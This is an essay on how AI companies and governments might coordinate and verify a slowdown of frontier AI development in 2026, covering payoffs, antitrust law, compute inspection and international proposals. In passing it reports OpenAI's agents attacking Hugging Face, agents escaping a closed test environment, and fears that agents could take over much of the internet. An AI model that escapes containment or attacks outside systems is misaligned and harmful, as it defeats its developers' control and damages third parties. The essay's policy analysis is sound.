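When the agreement needs all three signatures, a company can't lose by signing, because it never has to slow down alone. But any company can block the agreement by refusing. When two signatures are enough, the agreement can take effect even if one company refuses, but each company would prefer to be the one that refuses, because it would get 8 while the two that signed got 4. All three may therefore wait for the others to sign first.

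If Rowan is in another country and will never sign, a promise that needs three signatures never takes effect. Larch and Alder could still sign one that needs two, since they would get 4 each instead of 3. The two-company promise works only if Rowan is far enough behind. If Rowan could win many of their customers in six months, Larch and Alder's payoff for slowing down might fall from 4 each to 2, and both would go back to racing.

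The tables also assume that companies keep their promises. Once all three have signed, a company that secretly races gets 8 instead of 6, so the expected penalty has to be more than 2 to deter this. The more likely inspectors are to catch the company, the smaller the actual penalty can be. With a 25% chance of being caught, it must be more than 8, which is everything the company stands to earn, while with an 80% chance, just over 2.5 is enough.

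### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

AI company employees followed on 28 July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub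 Pachocki.

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary. They were not promising to slow down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for acting early because companies and governments can't improvise cooperation in an emergency. That is a good reason to start on inspection methods, which take years to develop. But competitors could easily sign the letter because it set no limit and no date.

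Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

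Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without its rivals. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

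Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. President Trump rejected the idea, but 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to an AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026).

The leaders had agreed on a direction but not on how much each company would slow down. In a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, Amodei said Anthropic would prefer to limit the best models without restricting developers who were catching up. That partly answers the charge that Anthropic wants rules that protect its lead. But such a limit would also shrink the lead that gives the leader room to take precautions, so it would have to cover the followers too once they caught up.

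### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claimed that public statements by the companies' leaders were part of an illegal agreement to slow development, and that slower development would make their subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent other paying subscribers across the United States.

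American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their products for safety could face the same objection.

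The subscribers' argument is weaker on whether there was an agreement at all. Amodei published an essay, and three rivals praised it. Ten days later, on 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models between them. The companies had probably finished those models before the essay appeared, so the releases don't prove that nobody slowed down, but they hardly suggest a conspiracy to hold back products.

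The subscribers object to private agreements between the companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

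Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-sponsored the 2025 bill on compulsory testing, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

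In November the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems a sensible compromise for talks about testing methods or security. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. But guidance would be a much weaker basis for an agreement on how fast to develop products, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

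### Who slowed down

Anthropic acted alone when it delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a language model, by six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was also pausing training, for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI was responding to its own accident, which a company might do even if it had no rivals.

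On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay. They called for AI companies to set joint safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it surpasses human intelligence, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). The essay brought the two companies closer to agreeing on a shared limit, but it did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

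Critics doubt how much Anthropic was willing to give up. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. The later training delay partly addresses this doubt. Despite the calls of 2026, no group of companies has yet slowed down together, so no one has tested whether a conditional promise would hold.

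### How inspectors could check a limit

A limit on computing power is probably the easiest to check, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. If an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the limit in 29 days. A secret one with 5,000 of the same chips would need 19 months. Inspectors could therefore overlook a few small data centres, at least for a while, without missing a large training run.

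Inspectors would still need to know what the declared chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep records of the whole run. Inspectors would check that the recorded training produces the saved snapshots. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large uncounted supply.

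Inspectors could check a training run without repeating all of it by recalculating a random sample of the segments in the developer's records. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, a sample of 50 would give inspectors a 92% chance of finding at least one false segment. The developer could also leave a whole data centre out of records that look complete, so tracking chips matters as much as reading the records.

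People can catch what the records leave out. Evaluators inside a company can ask why a team has moved to an undeclared project, and employees can report violations. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Embedding them is practical among American companies, but it is much harder to imagine China letting an American non-profit work inside its leading developers, or the United States accepting Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

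Secure hardware might reduce the trust these agreements require. A chip could produce a signed record of its work, or be designed not to join a very large training run without permission, and inspectors would not need to see the developer's data or methods. But a chip's owner can open it and tamper with it. Chips already in use may lack the necessary features, and a government might suspect that a rival's security device could also be used to spy on it or switch off its data centres.

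*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods that states could eventually use to verify agreements on AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Using several methods together would make cheating much harder, but most of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

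Even perfect records of computing power would leave gaps. A fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve, because developers can do more with the same computing power. Some training can also look like ordinary work for customers. In one stage of modern training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes, and much of the computing goes into generating answers, as it does when customers use a model.

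Safety institutions without constraining power could help with most of this. AISI could try to defeat a proposed chip before governments relied on it. METR could measure whether two developers' models had reached the same level of capability, so that a limit meant the same thing for both. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly can't punish a country that breaks the rules, but the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

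Karpf objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that inspection alone would not deter a company that didn't mind getting caught. But one body can inspect while another imposes the penalties, as in the nuclear case. The inspector needs access that no party can withdraw. AISI had no such access in September, when the White House could interrupt its work with a request to two companies.

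### Chinese and open-weight models

Foreign developers are the hardest outsiders to deal with. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model that could compete with the latest American ones, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights. American technology shares fell at the news.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, which roughly indicates how long closed developers could slow down by themselves before losing their lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is between a fifth and a third of that gap. If an agreement among American companies delayed them by a full year, and open-weight developers kept up their pace, those developers would be five to eight months ahead by the end of it. The one or two years that Amodei hopes for would therefore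 require Chinese cooperation or some way to slow Chinese developers.

The calculation probably exaggerates how fast outsiders would catch up. The estimate covers only hacking. Also, some developers improve their models by distillation, training them on the answers of better models, and they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Such a crackdown would also help an agreement last longer.

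*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can't undo a mistake once it has released a model's weights, and that users can remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. Licence terms don't help much. Meta's licence banned military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes. An agreement would therefore have to make developers test an open-weight model before they published it, since a penalty afterwards could not undo the release.

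Export controls can't fix this either. The June order against Anthropic worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. It couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody can turn off an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

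The most obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, which developers need to train their next model and to run the current one for many users. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. The requirement was meant to stop smuggling, but inspectors checking compliance with an agreement would need the same information.

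Chip controls could therefore help slow those who refuse to sign an agreement, and help punish a country that breaks one by cutting off its access to chips. But they could also make an agreement less likely. If the Chinese government expects the United States to restrict its chips whatever China does, it has little reason to accept limits as well. The controls would be more useful in bargaining if the United States offered to relax some of them in return for inspections.

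Chatham House complains more broadly that both governments argue about who may have AI and pay too little attention to what it does. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American data centre. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them, and it would hurt start-ups that depend on cheap open-weight models. This is a good reason for a limit to cover American developers too, but Chinese competition is still just as much of an obstacle to getting them to accept one.

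There are small signs that cooperation is possible. In July President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, although he was also promoting a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised the move. A hotline doesn't limit anyone, but if the two governments had an agreement, they would need one to sort out an apparent violation before either side withdrew.

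### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two initiatives in November tried to bring more countries together. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

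| What an agreement needs | Paris Call | UN secretary-general's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A shared limit | No common risk limits or deadlines | Left to the countries that negotiate the framework |
| A way to check it | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Independent oversight, with the details still to come |
| A cost for breaking it | None beyond embarrassment | Not yet decided |
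| An answer to outsiders | The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign | Open to every country |

The Paris Call exists and could be useful soon, because a developer that hears quickly about a rival's accident can check its own systems for the same fault. But it can't slow developers down, because signatories promise outside testing only when they consider it appropriate, and Google and Meta can compete without promising even that.

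The UN proposal could in principle include China and the United States, whose absence is the Paris Call's greatest weakness, but it would be slower. Even if countries met the one-year deadline, OpenAI could release about five or six more major models before then at its 2026 pace. A framework that needs almost every country's consent also tends to require little. The secretary-general can propose rules but can't impose them, and Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

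The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests a larger role for the UN, in which the General Assembly would hold talks specifically about verification, drawing on decades of arms control, and a body with broad international legitimacy would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The talks look achievable, since countries can develop inspection methods before they agree on what to limit. The certifying body would need the two leading AI powers to give it authority over their best models, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

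### The argument for staying ahead

Opponents of an agreement say it could be more dangerous than racing. If the United States slowed down and China secretly didn't, an authoritarian government might get the most powerful AI first. They also argue that a democracy with a large lead could later use some of that time to work on safety. Amodei accepts much of this, which is partly why he opposes a general pause and wants to keep export controls while negotiating.

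Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A slightly better model would not automatically give a country military control over others, because that control also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, it is unclear why the country that built it would still control it. China might also react dangerously if it saw the United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing rests on similar doubts about what the winner would gain.

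Mowshowitz adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. How much precaution it can take without losing that lead depends on how quickly it would discover cheating. Suppose American developers are four months ahead, inspectors need two months to detect a violation, and the developers need another month to return to full speed. A rival that cheated from the first day would gain at most three months and still be behind. If detection took six months, the rival could be three months ahead by the time the Americans returned to full speed.

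The argument for racing is strong against an agreement that nobody can check, but much weaker against a conditional one with fast inspections. It is also weaker against a short, modest slowdown than against a long pause, which would give a hidden violator more time to gain an advantage. American companies could start with an agreement among themselves that lasts a few months and lapses if a developer outside it gets too close to catching up. Existing evaluators could check compliance while researchers work on the hardware needed to verify an agreement with China.
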